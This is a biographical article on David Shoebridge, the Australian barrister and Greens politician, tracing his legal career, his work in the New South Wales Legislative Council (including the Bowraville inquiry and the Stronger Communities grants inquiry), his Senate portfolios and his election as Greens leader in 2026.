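# David Shoebridge: barrister, state legislator, senator and leader of the Australian Greens

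## Who is David Shoebridge, and what did he do before entering Parliament?

David Shoebridge (born in Sydney in 1971) is an Australian politician and former barrister who leads the Australian Greens, a left-wing party with roots in environmental campaigning. He has represented New South Wales, the country's most populous state, in the federal Senate since July 2022, after more than eleven years in the state's parliament. He became leader on 30 September 2026, after Larissa Waters stepped down because of ill health. He first won public office in 2004, so the description of him as a "newcomer" in Michael West Media's *Greens reveal new leader after former head steps down* (2026) fits his standing as a national leader but not his experience. The Australian Greens' *David Shoebridge* page currently lists him as the party's spokesperson for foreign affairs, defence, home affairs, justice, and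 digital rights and AI. These roles carry no ministerial power because the Greens are not in government.

Australia is a federation, so a voter in Sydney helps elect both the federal Parliament in Canberra and the New South Wales Parliament. The federal Parliament makes laws on matters such as defence, immigration and income tax, while the states run most hospitals, schools, roads and police. Each of the two parliaments has two houses. Whoever commands a majority in the lower house forms the government. The upper house (the Senate in Canberra, the Legislative Council in Sydney) reviews bills, holds inquiries and can reject legislation. Parties win upper-house seats roughly in proportion to their vote across a whole state, so a party with a tenth of the vote can hold several seats even though it would struggle to win any single district.

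The Greens draw most of their influence from the fact that governments often lack an upper-house majority. After the federal election of May 2025, RenewEconomy counted at least 28 senators for the governing Labor Party and 11 for the Greens, enough together to reach the 39 votes, out of 76, needed to pass a bill. The Nightly's *Australian news and politics live* reported that the Greens held the sole balance of power, meaning Labor needed them whenever the conservative opposition voted against a bill. The Greens lose this leverage when the two large parties agree. In November 2026 the Australian Greens announced that they had won an exemption for 1.2 million pensioners from a government bill on private health insurance. A day later they were attacking a gas deal between Labor and the Liberals, the main conservative party.

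### Legal career

NSW Parliament's *Mr David Shoebridge*, his entry among its former members, gives the most precise account of his working life before politics. He completed a Bachelor of Arts at Sydney University in 1993 and a Bachelor of Laws with honours in 1995. From March 1996 to March 1998 he was associate to a judge of the Family Court. He then worked as a solicitor at Taylor and Scott from June 1998 to March 2003, and as a barrister at Denman Chambers from March 2003 until he entered parliament in September 2010.

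Accounts of his legal career differ slightly. Some biographies say he spent thirteen years as a lawyer, but the parliamentary dates give a little over twelve in practice, or fourteen including his time as a judge's associate. In *Inaugural Speech of Mr David Shoebridge*, delivered to the Legislative Council on 22 September 2010, he said he worked for the judge for "the better part of three years", which is barely consistent with the roughly two years those dates suggest.

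Shoebridge worked as an associate to Eric Baker, a Family Court judge who sat on appeals. A judge's associate in Australia is usually a recent graduate who researches points of law, prepares files and manages the day's cases for one judge. The Family Court dealt with divorce, property division and disputes over children. Shoebridge recalled that when he gave a trite answer at the job interview about why he wanted the position, Baker replied that "whatever the law might be it has little to do with justice".

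Shoebridge then told a story about a judge who acted otherwise. After a contested hearing, the court had ordered a woman to sell the family home and split the proceeds with her former husband. She returned several times to ask for more time to find finance, until the court lost patience and ordered an immediate sale. In tears, she swore at the judge and threw a full glass of water at him. Shoebridge ducked, and the glass broke on the bench above his head. It was a serious contempt of court, and Shoebridge thought many judges would have prosecuted it. Baker told him to call the next matter and let her leave, because he thought she had enough troubles. Shoebridge told the story more than a decade later in an inaugural speech, a setting that invites flattering stories about mentors. The lesson he drew was that the rules had produced a defensible order but left the litigant ruined, and that any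 justice still possible depended on how the person with power chose to use it.

Shoebridge next worked at Taylor and Scott, which he described as a "union law firm". It acted mainly for the construction unions and their members. Solicitors in New South Wales work directly with clients, taking instructions, giving advice, gathering evidence, negotiating, and preparing cases for court. Shoebridge's clients were most often unions or injured workers, and he credited a senior colleague, David Coleman, with teaching him to put clients' interests ahead of the firm's.

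It is not entirely clear how he came to that side of the law. The headline of Henry Belot's profile for Guardian Australia (7 December 2025) describes a "tax-minimising lawyer" who became a "ferocious Greens warrior", and an elevator ride that changed his life. But the NSW Parliament's entry on Shoebridge lists no commercial firm, and its dates leave little room for one. They show a gap of some months between his law degree and the Family Court, and about three months between the court and Taylor and Scott. In his own 2010 account, Shoebridge went straight from the court to Taylor and Scott, and the only earlier work he mentioned was for the Royal Agricultural Society, as a cellarman and superintendent. Unless the entry is incomplete, any job in tax law was either very short or one he held as a student. He may well have turned away from commercial work, but if so he did it at the start of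 his career, before he had an established practice.

His union work soon extended beyond individual claims. Shoebridge (2022), in *First Speech*, his opening address to the Senate, said that he had acted for the construction union at the Cole royal commission, a public inquiry with power to compel witnesses and documents. John Howard's conservative government set it up in 2001 to investigate the building industry, and much of the inquiry concerned the conduct of unions. Shoebridge called it "viciously anti-union". He had represented one of the parties and so was not a neutral observer, but he described the experience as part of his first taste of real politics.

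He became a barrister in March 2003. Barristers in New South Wales are self-employed and normally receive their work from solicitors. They specialise in arguing cases in court and advising on difficult points of law. His practice centred on employment, discrimination and tort law. Tort law covers civil wrongs that do not depend on a contract, mainly negligence, and allows injured people to sue for damages.

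Shoebridge says he mainly represented employees, unions and injured workers as a barrister, alongside a wide range of other civil litigation. His clients don't necessarily show whom he preferred to represent, because barristers must generally accept any brief in their field when they are available. But solicitors choose whom to brief, and his five years at a union firm would have made him an obvious choice for cases on behalf of workers and unions.

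The one case he singled out from these years involved about a dozen workers whose employer, which he did not name, thought their redundancy package was far too generous. With their union's support, they went to the Equity Division of the state's Supreme Court, and Shoebridge won judgment for them. He concluded that union backing had let ordinary employees face their employer in court as equals. He had watched others, alone against a company or an insurer, give in because of the cost, the delay and the risk of losing. His argument for collective action draws on this experience and is plausible, because people who cannot afford to enforce their rights get little benefit from them.

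When he entered parliament, he said he would stop practising but would "keep my ticket", meaning his right to work as a barrister. His NSW Parliament entry lists interests including bushwalking, swimming, politics "and, no longer, the law".

### From Labor to the Greens

Shoebridge briefly joined the Labor Party in the mid-1990s, as was usual for a young lawyer with union clients. Unions had founded the party in the 1890s, and many are still affiliated with it. He was active in its branch at Stanmore, in Sydney's inner west, but grew dissatisfied as the larger party ignored the progressive resolutions that branch members passed. He objected to members' lack of influence as much as to the party's policies.

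His second quarrel with Labor came through his work. New South Wales requires employers to insure their workers against injury. Workers hurt on the job can claim wages and medical costs under this scheme without proving fault, and in some cases can also sue their employer for negligence. In the early 2000s the state's Labor government set out to reduce these entitlements, and its 2001 changes sharply restricted the right to sue. Although unions had created the Labor Party, Shoebridge's union clients sent him to the Legislative Council to lobby against the changes.

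There he met Lee Rhiannon, a Greens member of the Council since 1999, and John Kaye, who was then on her staff and later won a seat of his own. In his 2022 speech Shoebridge said that both listened to the workers' concerns, learned the history and took up the cause "when no-one else would". This is the account of a convert to the Greens, and it may be unfair to others who opposed the bill. But it convincingly explains why he changed parties, because on the issue he knew best as a lawyer, the Greens had helped his clients and Labor had opposed them.

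He also cited his lifelong bushwalking and the mass marches against war in those years as reasons for joining the Greens. He said hardly anyone in the federal Parliament took up the marchers' cause apart from the Greens senators Bob Brown and Kerry Nettle. He did not say when he decided to join, but it was between the fight over workers' compensation and March 2004, when he won a seat on his local council as a Green.

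Moving from union law to a green party was less of a change in New South Wales than it would have been in many places. In the early 1970s the state's builders' labourers' union, whose best-known leader was Jack Mundey, refused to work on projects that would have destroyed parkland or historic housing. These refusals became known as green bans. In his 2010 speech Shoebridge named them as one of two origins of the Greens, along with the Tasmanian campaigns to save Lake Pedder and the Franklin River from dams. Mundey's union later became part of the construction union that Shoebridge represented, so he could present his former clients and his party as belonging to the same tradition. Other Greens might give the Tasmanian campaigns more weight.

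### Woollahra Council and party office

While working as a barrister, Shoebridge served on the council of Woollahra, a wealthy municipality in Sydney's eastern suburbs that is not a natural stronghold for a left-wing party. He won his seat on 27 March 2004, was re-elected in September 2008 and served until September 2012. He ran unsuccessfully for deputy mayor within weeks of his first election, then won the post in September 2004 and held it for one year under an independent mayor, Geoffrey Rundle.

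Councils in New South Wales look after local roads, parks, rubbish collection and libraries, and they decide many building applications. They exist under state law, and the state can overrule them. Shoebridge told the Legislative Council that six years as one of the state's 75 Greens councillors had taught him that local democracy was "far from perfect" but closest to the people, since councillors and their staff know the local streets. He objected to Part 3A of the state's planning act, which allowed the planning minister to take over the approval of major projects. He accepted that railways, ports and hospitals might need a state decision after proper consultation, but argued that marinas, hotels and apartment blocks did not. The usual reply is that councils tend to protect existing residents at the expense of people who need somewhere to live. This is a serious objection in a city as expensive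 as Sydney, and he did not address it in the speech.

He ran unsuccessfully for both state and federal parliament in 2007. In March he stood for Vaucluse, a safe conservative seat in the state's lower house held by the opposition leader, Peter Debnam. In November he stood for the Senate, but the Greens won no seat in New South Wales. From August 2008 to August 2010 he was convenor of the Greens NSW, a central role in the party's organisation. The party made decisions by consensus and, by his count, had some 55 local groups. During those two years he also sat on the executive of the Local Government Association, which represented the state's councils.

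Shoebridge entered state parliament after Sylvia Hale, a Greens member of the New South Wales Legislative Council, resigned partway through her term. The two houses of parliament fill such vacancies without a public vote, by sitting together and electing a replacement from the departing member's party. Shoebridge took the seat on 7 September 2010, a date also given in his author's biography at On Line Opinion, and for two years he was both a local councillor and a state legislator. The Queenslander's *New Greens leader ‘angry’ on behalf of everyday workers* (2026) described his decade in state politics as having come about "almost by accident". The timing of Hale's resignation was partly luck, but Shoebridge was well prepared for the seat, having already contested two parliamentary elections, won two council elections and run the state party's organisation for two years.

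## What did he do in the New South Wales upper house?

Shoebridge took over Sylvia Hale's seat in September 2010, when its term had about six months left. Members of the Legislative Council serve eight years, and half of the 42 seats come up for election every four years. Greens members put him first on their ticket for the March 2011 election. He won a seat then and again in 2019, and resigned on 11 April 2022 to run for the Senate.

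Labor governed the state for his first six months, and a Liberal-National coalition governed for the rest of his time there. Neither government had a majority in the Council. A bill needs the support of both houses, so one that a member introduces without the government's backing rarely becomes law. But the Council can set up an inquiry, question witnesses or order ministers to produce documents without the lower house's agreement. In the 1990s it suspended a Labor treasurer, Michael Egan, for withholding papers, and in 1998 the High Court upheld its power to do so. When ministers claim that a document is privileged, members may still read it but not publish it, and an independent arbiter, usually a retired judge, advises whether the claim is sound.

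According to NSW Parliament, Shoebridge sat on the Privileges Committee in 2013 when it inquired into whether an earlier government had failed to hand over papers on Mount Penny, a coal area at the centre of a corruption scandal.

### Pay and injury laws

In 2011 the new Coalition government introduced a bill that required the Industrial Relations Commission, the state's independent pay tribunal, to apply the government's wages policy. In practice this held most public-sector pay rises to 2.5 per cent a year. On 2 June Shoebridge spoke against the bill for five hours and 58 minutes. SBS reported that this broke the chamber's 1991 record for a continuous speech, and that Labor and the Greens wanted the debate adjourned to 14 June so that the public could discuss a bill affecting more than 300,000 workers. In a passage reprinted in New Matilda's *Why David Shoebridge Couldn't Stop Talking*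 (2011), he called the bill an "ambush" that left public employees "no reasonable way to exercise their industrial right" to fair pay.

The speech delayed the bill, but the government won a vote to end the debate by 20 to 17, and the cap became law. A Labor government removed the cap in 2023 after years of union campaigning, so the speech, made twelve years earlier, deserves little of the credit.

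He had more success in June 2012 on workers' compensation, which he knew from his legal practice. The government was cutting payments to injured workers but had exempted police. Firefighters went on strike, reportedly for the first time since 1956, and Shoebridge pressed for amendments in the Council. Firefighters and paramedics ended up with the same protection as police, but most other workers still lost entitlements. Shoebridge helped win that protection, though the strike probably mattered more, and the Greens held only five seats and could not have passed an amendment alone.

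### The Bowraville murders

Three Aboriginal children, Colleen Walker-Craig, Evelyn Greenup and Clinton Speedy-Duroux, were murdered in the small town of Bowraville within five months in 1990 and 1991. Police charged one man over two of the deaths, and juries acquitted him in separate trials. New Matilda (2014) blamed the lack of a conviction on a bungled original investigation that it said was severely undermined by racism.

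In November 2013 Shoebridge moved for an inquiry into how the families had experienced these events. The Standing Committee on Law and Justice, of which he was a member, reported unanimously a year later, with 15 recommendations on police training and procedures and the law on retrials. The Macleay Argus article *Committee finds independent arbiter should assess any new push for Bowraville murders* reported that the committee also wanted an independent assessor, such as a retired senior judge, to consider any new application for a retrial.

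Several people share the credit for the inquiry. The families had campaigned for more than two decades, and Gary Jubelin, the detective who reinvestigated the case, had campaigned with them. David Clarke, a conservative Liberal, chaired the committee. New Matilda's *Once Teary-Eyed, Baird’s Parliament Turns Its Back On Bowraville Families* (2016) called him Shoebridge's "unlikely political ally". A Labor member, Moselmane (2014), in *Standing Committee on Law and Justice*, described Shoebridge as committed to the issue in "heart, soul and mind". That praise from a rival party suggests Shoebridge did more than move the motion.

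The legal obstacle was double jeopardy, the rule against trying someone again after an acquittal. New South Wales allows an exception for murder if there is "fresh and compelling" evidence. Evidence is not fresh if prosecutors "adduced" it at the first trial, or could have with reasonable diligence. The families wanted one court to hear the evidence about all three children together, which no jury had done. Their chances depended largely on whether "adduced" meant offered by prosecutors or admitted by a judge. If it meant offered, evidence that a judge would have excluded at the first trial could never become fresh, even if the law later made it admissible.

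Recommendation 8 asked the government to review this part of the law. The attorney-general, Gabrielle Upton, gave the task to James Wood, a former Supreme Court judge. The state's Aboriginal Land Council welcomed this in *Hope for Bowraville families from Government review* (2015). Wood advised against a change. Shoebridge then brought a private bill to broaden the exception, but Liberal and Labor members, including some from the original committee, voted it down. Leonie Duroux, a representative of the families, called this a "betrayal" in Port Macquarie News' *Betrayal Bowraville families watch as parliamentarians break their promises*. The committee had unanimously recommended a review, and a member could support that without supporting the bill, though her anger is easy to understand.

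In May 2016 Upton asked the Court of Criminal Appeal to order a retrial. Two earlier attorneys-general had declined to apply for one, so the inquiry probably helped bring about the application. The court refused in September 2018. It held that "adduced" meant offered, and that prosecutors could have offered the main evidence earlier. Shoebridge's bill would have reversed this reading. He tried again with a second bill. The House in Review's *Double jeopardy bill inquiry update* (2019), on the Council's news site, recorded that the Law and Justice Committee met the families soon after reporting on that bill. Shoebridge had helped the families get a public hearing and a day in court, but not a retrial, and no one had been convicted.

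### Child abuse and the "Ellis defence"

In September 2012, at a public meeting in Newcastle, Shoebridge joined the journalist Joanne McCarthy and the police whistleblower Peter Fox in calling for a royal commission into child sexual abuse in the Catholic Church and other institutions. Two months later, the federal government announced one. Shoebridge was one of many people calling for an inquiry, and McCarthy's reporting and the survivors' testimony had done much more to build pressure for it.

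His more distinctive work was on the rules for suing the church. The "Ellis defence" is named after John Ellis, a former altar boy who sued over abuse by a priest. In 2007 the state's Court of Appeal ruled that he had no one to sue except the priest, who had died. The archdiocese was an unincorporated association, a group with no separate legal existence, so it could not be a defendant. The trustees who held its property were a legal entity, but they were not liable for the abuse because they had not appointed or supervised the priest. A survivor could therefore prove the abuse and still have no claim on the church's assets.

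Shoebridge introduced bills to make those assets available to survivors and to abolish the time limits on their claims. The government did not adopt his bills, but it later made both changes through its own legislation. It removed the time limits in 2016, and from 2019 institutions without legal personality had to provide a proper defendant. The royal commission had recommended both reforms in September 2015. Shoebridge was right to propose the changes early, and his bills kept the problem before parliament, but the government probably acted because of the commission's authority.

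### Drug dogs, police oversight and the Powerhouse Museum

New South Wales police use sniffer dogs at railway stations, festivals and other public places, and may search people the dogs single out. In 2014 Shoebridge launched Sniff Off, a Facebook page where people reported the dogs' locations. He also obtained police figures through freedom of information requests and questions in parliament, and used them to argue that the dogs were wrong up to 80 per cent of the time.

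The figure refers to searches in which police found no drugs after a dog had reacted to someone. It does not show how often the dogs react to people in general, or how often they miss drugs. Police replied that a dog may correctly smell traces on someone who has handled drugs earlier. That is a fair defence of the dogs' accuracy, but it does little to justify searching people who are carrying nothing. The state Ombudsman had already found in 2006 that police discovered no drugs in about three in four such searches, so Shoebridge was publicising a known problem with newer figures. He did not change the practice, and in 2019 the government refused a coroner's recommendation that police stop using the dogs at music festivals.

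He had more influence, though less visibly, on who investigates the police. From November 2014 he was deputy chair of a select committee on Operation Prospect, the Ombudsman's long investigation of a police bugging scandal. The House in Review's *In the House Tuesday 16 June 2020* (2020) traced the origins of the Law Enforcement Conduct Commission, the state's police watchdog, to a review recommended by the Council's first inquiry into Operation Prospect. In June 2020 the Greens proposed an amendment to extend its commissioners' terms from five years to ten, for continuity. The government argued that longer terms would conflict with the original review and with the rules for the state's anti-corruption commission. The vote tied at 18 each, and the chair followed convention and voted to leave the bill unchanged.

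The clearest example of how he used the power to order documents is the Powerhouse, a museum of science and design that the government planned to move from Ultimo, near central Sydney, to Parramatta in the west. On 12 April 2018 the Council passed his motion ordering the release of the business case. He deserves most of the credit for the order, which Labor, smaller parties and one Liberal supported. The government still went ahead with its plans for Parramatta, but in July 2020, after a long campaign by residents and people in the arts, it agreed to keep a museum at Ultimo as well. By then he was also deputy chair of a select committee on the project.

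### The Stronger Communities grants

On 5 June 2019 Shoebridge became chair of the Public Accountability Committee, the most powerful position he held in state politics. The committee examines how the state government spends money and makes decisions. Its chair helps decide which witnesses to call and what to ask them, and drafts the report for the other members to amend.

The committee's best-known inquiry grew out of the government's council mergers. In 2016 the government merged 44 local councils into 20 and set up the Stronger Communities Fund to help the new councils, with $10 million where two had merged and $15 million where three had. Shoebridge, a former councillor, campaigned with residents and councils against forced mergers. The government abandoned the remaining ones in July 2017. It then used the fund's leftover money, plus some more, for a second round of grants worth $252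 million.

In *Integrity of grant program administration*, published by the Audit Office of NSW in February 2022, the Auditor-General found that this second round "lacked integrity". Fifty-five councils were eligible and 24 received money. The government had privately decided to favour councils that had cooperated over mergers, but it left this out of the guidelines, which it never published. No one assessed the projects on merit. The premier and deputy premier chose what to fund for 22 of the 24 councils between June 2018 and June 2019, a period that included a state election. The only record of their approval was a series of emails from their staff, and the Office of Local Government paid the grants without asking for the reasons behind them.

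About 96 per cent of the money went to projects in Coalition-held electorates. The Coalition had won 54 of the 93 lower-house seats in 2015, and eligible councils were not spread evenly across the state, which may account for part of the imbalance. But the government had kept no records that could explain a gap that wide. Hornsby council in northern Sydney alone received $90 million, although it had never merged. It had lost territory and the income from it to neighbouring Parramatta, which may justify some compensation but does not explain the secrecy.

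The affair was already public when Shoebridge's committee began its inquiry. The *Report on investigation into pork barrelling in NSW* (2022), by the state's Independent Commission Against Corruption, gives the sequence. "Pork barrelling" is the use of public money to win votes for a party. Media reports and complaints about the fund appeared in May 2020, and the commission began its own investigation. The committee's inquiry followed on 3 July, and the Auditor-General announced an audit the same month.

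Unlike the auditor, who had no power to compel ministers or their staff to give evidence or documents, the committee could question political advisers in public. A senior adviser to the premier, Gladys Berejiklian, told it that she had probably shredded papers relating to the premier's approval of grants and deleted the electronic copies. Her testimony publicly explained a gap in the records that an audit of departmental files might have left unexplained. After a separate complaint, the State Archives and Records Authority examined the matter and found in January 2021 that the premier's office had broken the State Records Act by disposing of working advice notes without authorisation.

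Berejiklian argued in her defence that pork barrelling was common to all governments and not illegal. The committee made adverse findings about the fund in its reports of March 2021 and February 2022, and the Auditor-General independently reached similar conclusions. The Auditor-General's conclusions were much harder for the government to dismiss as the work of its opponents, because Shoebridge, who chaired the committee, was a Green who had campaigned against the mergers.

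In August 2022, ICAC answered part of Berejiklian's defence by concluding that pork barrelling can amount to corrupt conduct, for example when a minister favours party interests in a scheme whose guidelines promise grants on merit. It said ministers may hope for political benefit, but this must not be their main motive for using a power in a way that conflicts with its public purpose. The commission made no finding against any individual over the fund. It had stopped pursuing that line of investigation partly because other bodies, including Shoebridge's committee, had already made findings and a government review was under way. The committee's inquiry may therefore have helped reform the system while making it slightly less likely that anyone would be held personally accountable.

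Dominic Perrottet, who succeeded Berejiklian, ordered a review of grants in November 2021, and the government supported all 19 of its recommendations, at least in principle. In 2022 the government issued a revised guide to grants and amended the law to make parts of the guide enforceable (NSW Parliament, *Integrity in government*, 2023). Shoebridge's committee was one of several causes of these reforms, but it was the first official inquiry to report on the grants themselves, eleven months before the auditor.

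He had less to do with what happened later. In June 2024, according to Australian Property Journal's *Council ordered to repay $36m to state govt* (2024), a Labor government ordered Hornsby to return about $36 million of a $40 million grant for a park. The minister, Ron Hoenig, called the fund one of the "most egregious examples of pork barrelling". But the government ordered the repayment because the council had made little progress and left most of the money unspent, according to NSW Government's *Hornsby Council to pay back $36 million in unspent Stronger Communities grant*. The council received more time to spend a separate $50 million grant on a former quarry, where construction was well advanced.

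### Left Renewal and the censure

Some criticism of Shoebridge came from within his own party. Left Renewal, an openly anti-capitalist faction, formed in the New South Wales Greens in late 2016. The federal leader, Richard Di Natale, rejected its views and suggested that its members find another party. Shoebridge and Lee Rhiannon, by then a senator, defended the group's formation in a 2017 Guardian article. Neither joined it, but one of Shoebridge's staff, Tom Raue, urged other Greens to do so, and former activists later alleged that the group had worked to support the two politicians' offices. Shoebridge could defend the members' right to organise without endorsing all their aims, but his critics could reasonably see him as more than a bystander.

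The Council rebuked Shoebridge on 16 June 2020, during the Black Lives Matter protests. Two days earlier, police had arrested a part-time member of his staff for spray-painting a statue of Captain James Cook in Sydney's Hyde Park. The slogans on the statue of Cook, who claimed eastern Australia for Britain in 1770, included "sovereignty never ceded". The government's leader in the Council, Damien Tudehope, moved to censure Shoebridge for failing to address public concern about the incident. The motion also accused him of endangering the Gumbaynggirr people, an Aboriginal community on the north coast, by visiting a protest in their area after attending a large rally in Sydney during the pandemic.

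Shoebridge had said he would not dismiss the employee for something done outside working hours. According to The House in Review, he told the Council that the Gumbaynggirr had invited him, and that members should be working to end injustices to Aboriginal people instead of debating the motion. Sydney Criminal Lawyers' *Nothing But Utter Contempt*, a sympathetic account on a law firm's website, added that he had already commented publicly on the arrest, but Tudehope's complaint was that he should have condemned the act. The invitation explained why Shoebridge went but did not address the second charge, which concerned infection.

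The motion passed by 31 votes to 6, with both Labor and the government in favour. The censure expressed disapproval but carried no penalty for Shoebridge. In July a magistrate convicted the employee and imposed fines totalling $1,760 (Pedestrian.TV, 2020). Two days after the censure, Shoebridge joined a new select committee on First Nations people in custody, and he became its deputy chair in July. He also continued to chair the Public Accountability Committee until he left the Council.

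## What has he done as a senator, and how did he become Greens leader?

In March 2021, while Shoebridge was chairing the inquiry into the Stronger Communities grants, Greens members in New South Wales put him first on their Senate ticket through preselection, the internal vote that decides who stands for a party and in what order. He left the Legislative Council in April 2022, shortly before federal nominations closed, and Sue Higginson took his seat. In *Inaugural speech of Ms Sue Higginson* (2022), delivered four days before the federal election, she predicted that he would stay "at the forefront of Greens politics".

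Each state elects six senators at an ordinary election, and a candidate needs about one-seventh of the vote, or 14.3 per cent, to win a seat. The Greens won roughly 11.5 per cent in New South Wales, nearly three points more than in 2019 but still less than Shoebridge needed. Australians rank their choices, and when a candidate is eliminated, the ballots pass to the voters' next preference. Those preferences made up Shoebridge's shortfall. The Greens gained the seat from Labor, whose senator Kristina Keneally had given it up to run, unsuccessfully, for the lower house. His six-year term began on 1 July 2022.

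### Portfolios

A Greens spokesperson speaks for the party on one policy area, advises its other members on bills in that area, negotiates amendments and drafts the party's own proposals. Much of the work is questioning officials at Senate estimates, the regular hearings on how departments spend money and run their programs. Michael West Media called Shoebridge's approach there "forthright".

In June 2022 Greens leader Adam Bandt gave Shoebridge the portfolios of justice, defence and veterans' affairs, and digital rights. By June 2025 Shoebridge also covered home affairs and immigration, and Bandt's successor, Larissa Waters, added foreign affairs (Australian Greens, *Greens Leader announces portfolios for the 48th Parliament*, 2025). On 7 September 2026 the party also formally made him its AI spokesperson (Australian Greens, 2026).

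He kept all of this when he became leader. In November 2026 the Australian Greens listed his portfolios as:

- foreign affairs, peace and nuclear disarmament
- defence and veterans' affairs
- home affairs, immigration, citizenship and multicultural affairs
- justice, including the attorney-general's area, drug law reform, firearms, territory rights and the National Anti-Corruption Commission
- digital rights and AI

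That is a heavy load for a party leader. Waters had kept three portfolios.

### Justice

Shoebridge's most ambitious bill would have legalised cannabis for adults across the country. The states normally decide whether people may possess or sell a drug, but a valid federal law would override their bans. He based the bill mainly on the federal power over intellectual property. A new national agency would have registered cannabis strains, much as an existing scheme registers new plant varieties, and licensed people to grow and sell them. Adults could also have grown up to six plants at home.

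The party consulted the public on a draft and released the results on 4 August 2023, according to the Australian Greens' *Latest News, Articles & Media*. Shoebridge introduced the bill that month. A Senate committee recommended against it in May 2024. In November the Senate rejected it by 24 votes to 13, with Labor and the Coalition opposed. Opponents feared that more people would use the drug heavily and harm their mental health. Shoebridge answered that people already used it widely, and that prohibition gave them criminal records and left the profits to organised crime. No court has tested his constitutional argument. The party's website still listed legalisation as a current campaign in December 2026.

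He has also pressed the National Anti-Corruption Commission, which began work in July 2023, to be more open and active. When Parliament debated the law that created it, the Greens objected to a rule that allows public hearings only in "exceptional circumstances". Shoebridge had seen in New South Wales how much public questioning could reveal. The usual argument for private hearings is that public ones can ruin the reputations of people who are never charged.

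His criticism grew sharper in June 2024, when the commission declined to investigate six people referred to it over Robodebt, an unlawful federal scheme that used automated income averaging to raise debts against welfare recipients. The commission's independent inspector later found that its head, Paul Brereton, had stayed too closely involved in the decision despite knowing one of the six. The commission then asked a former judge from outside the organisation to reconsider the matter, and in February 2025 it announced that it would investigate. Shoebridge was one of many critics, and the main reason for the reversal was the inspector's finding, which supported his complaint about how the commission had handled the case.

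The Greens had a more direct effect on gun laws. In January 2026, the month after the mass shooting at Bondi Beach, their votes helped Labor pass tighter controls and a national buyback. Shoebridge's justice portfolio includes firearms, although the attack had created most of the pressure for change.

### Defence and foreign affairs

Shoebridge is one of the Senate's most persistent opponents of AUKUS, a defence pact between Australia, Britain and the United States. Under a plan announced in March 2023, Australia would buy at least three nuclear-powered submarines from the United States in the 2030s and later build its own to a design shared with Britain. The government estimated that the plan would cost A$268 billion to A$368 billion over three decades. Shoebridge argues that the pact takes money from public services, ties Australia to American plans for a war with China and leaves the country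 with nuclear waste.

Shoebridge's most effective questions about AUKUS concerned whether the submarines would arrive. Australia agreed to pay about US$3 billion to expand American shipyards, but American law allows the sale only if the president certifies that it will not weaken the United States' own undersea forces. At Senate estimates, Shoebridge asked officials whether Australia would get its money back if no submarines arrived, and they could not point to a refund clause. This is a real risk, though not a decisive argument against the plan. Supporters reply that nuclear-powered submarines can travel much farther and stay submerged much longer than Australia's ageing diesel-electric fleet. Both large parties back AUKUS, so the Greens cannot stop it with their Senate votes.

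Shoebridge may have influenced one detail of a bill on naval nuclear safety. In 2024 he warned that it could let Britain and the United States send submarine waste to Australia. Labor said it had no such plan, but amended the bill to rule out storing spent fuel from British or American submarines.

In September 2023 he joined five other federal politicians in Washington to lobby for Julian Assange, the Australian founder of WikiLeaks. Assange was in a British prison, fighting extradition to the United States on charges over publishing secret American documents. The group ranged from the Greens to the conservative former deputy prime minister Barnaby Joyce, which made the campaign hard to dismiss as a left-wing cause. Assange came home in June 2024 after pleading guilty to one charge. The visit added to the pressure for his release, but the delegation doesn't deserve much of the credit, because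 the plea deal followed years of legal argument and direct requests from the Australian government.

Shoebridge has also called for Australia to stop exporting parts for the F-35, an American fighter jet that Israel has used in Gaza. In August 2025 he said that an export ban would ground Israel's fleet. He was probably overstating the short-term effect, because Israel holds spares and most parts go into a pool shared by every country that flies the jet. But Australian companies are the only suppliers of some components, so a complete halt could eventually affect Israel's fleet and Australia's own air force. The government says that it sends no weapons to Israel and that the parts are non-lethal. This is a weak answer, since the jet needs its parts to drop bombs.

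### The leadership ballot

Waters had led the Greens since May 2025, after Bandt lost his seat at the federal election. She resigned suddenly at the end of September 2026 because of chronic kidney disease, according to MacroBusiness' *Finally, a Greens leader with common sense?* (2026). On the morning of 30 September, The Queenslander's *Greens newcomers announce leadership tilt* (2026) reported that Shoebridge was running to replace her, and he won soon after noon.

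It was the party's first contested leadership ballot. Mehreen Faruqi resigned as deputy leader to run. Like Shoebridge, she had moved from the New South Wales upper house to the Senate. Sarah Hanson-Young managed the party's business in the Senate and had been a senator since 2008. Both had far more federal experience than Shoebridge, who ran on a joint ticket with Steph Hodgins-May, a Victorian senator only since 2024. Hodgins-May, who had chaired a Senate inquiry into gas taxation, became deputy leader, and the pair soon made a gas tax central to their program.

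The electorate was tiny, as the Greens had only eleven federal politicians, ten of them senators, when Waters allocated portfolios in June 2025. On the eve of the vote, Max Chandler-Mather, a former Greens MP, urged the party to let all its members choose the leader, as the Greens do in Britain and New Zealand. The Queenslander's *Greens leader branches out as party turns over new leaf* (2026) reported that Faruqi repeated the call hours after losing. A wider vote would give a leader a stronger mandate among members, but could also produce one whom few of the party's senators wanted to follow.

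Shoebridge and Hodgins-May promised not to "reform Labor, but to replace them". Bob Brown, the party's founding leader, had voiced the same ambition for decades. Nathan Fioritti, a political scientist at Monash University, told AAP that the wording came almost entirely from Zack Polanski, the leader of the Greens in England and Wales. Polanski's party had risen from 9 per cent to a peak of 18 per cent at local elections in May 2026, though local results do not reliably predict a national vote.

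The Australian Greens won about 12 per cent of the vote at each of the last two federal elections and had barely moved in the polls since, while One Nation, a right-wing populist party, reached the high 20s. The Queenslander reported that about 30 per cent of Generation Z, and a higher share of young women, put the Greens first, but that support began to fall after about age 45. Shoebridge partly blamed concentrated media ownership for the party's stagnation. That may explain some of it, but One Nation's rise suggests that voters were willing to leave the large parties and that the Greens were not winning most of those who did.

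To replace Labor, the Greens would have to overtake it in dozens of lower-house districts. In 2025 Labor won 94 of the 150 seats and the Greens won one. Preferences make the task harder in one respect, because most Greens voters rank Labor above the conservatives and so their ballots often help elect a Labor member.

### Military aid to Ukraine

Within days of his election, Shoebridge faced criticism for his position on Ukraine. The Greens support humanitarian aid and a full embargo on Russian oil, but he opposes sending weapons unless the United Nations Security Council approves. His party objects to the international arms trade in general, and he has similar reasons for his position on the F-35.

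*Greens slammed as 'stupid' for opposing Ukraine military aid* (Daffey, 2026) reported that Eugene Hawryszko, president of the Association of Ukrainians in Victoria, was angry and asked how anyone could think Ukraine did not need help. Ukraine's ambassador, Vasyl Myroshnychenko, also objected. A week later, *Ukraine stance ‘less sustainable than single-use plastic’* (Bourke, 2026) quoted in its headline an attack by the head of parliament's intelligence committee.

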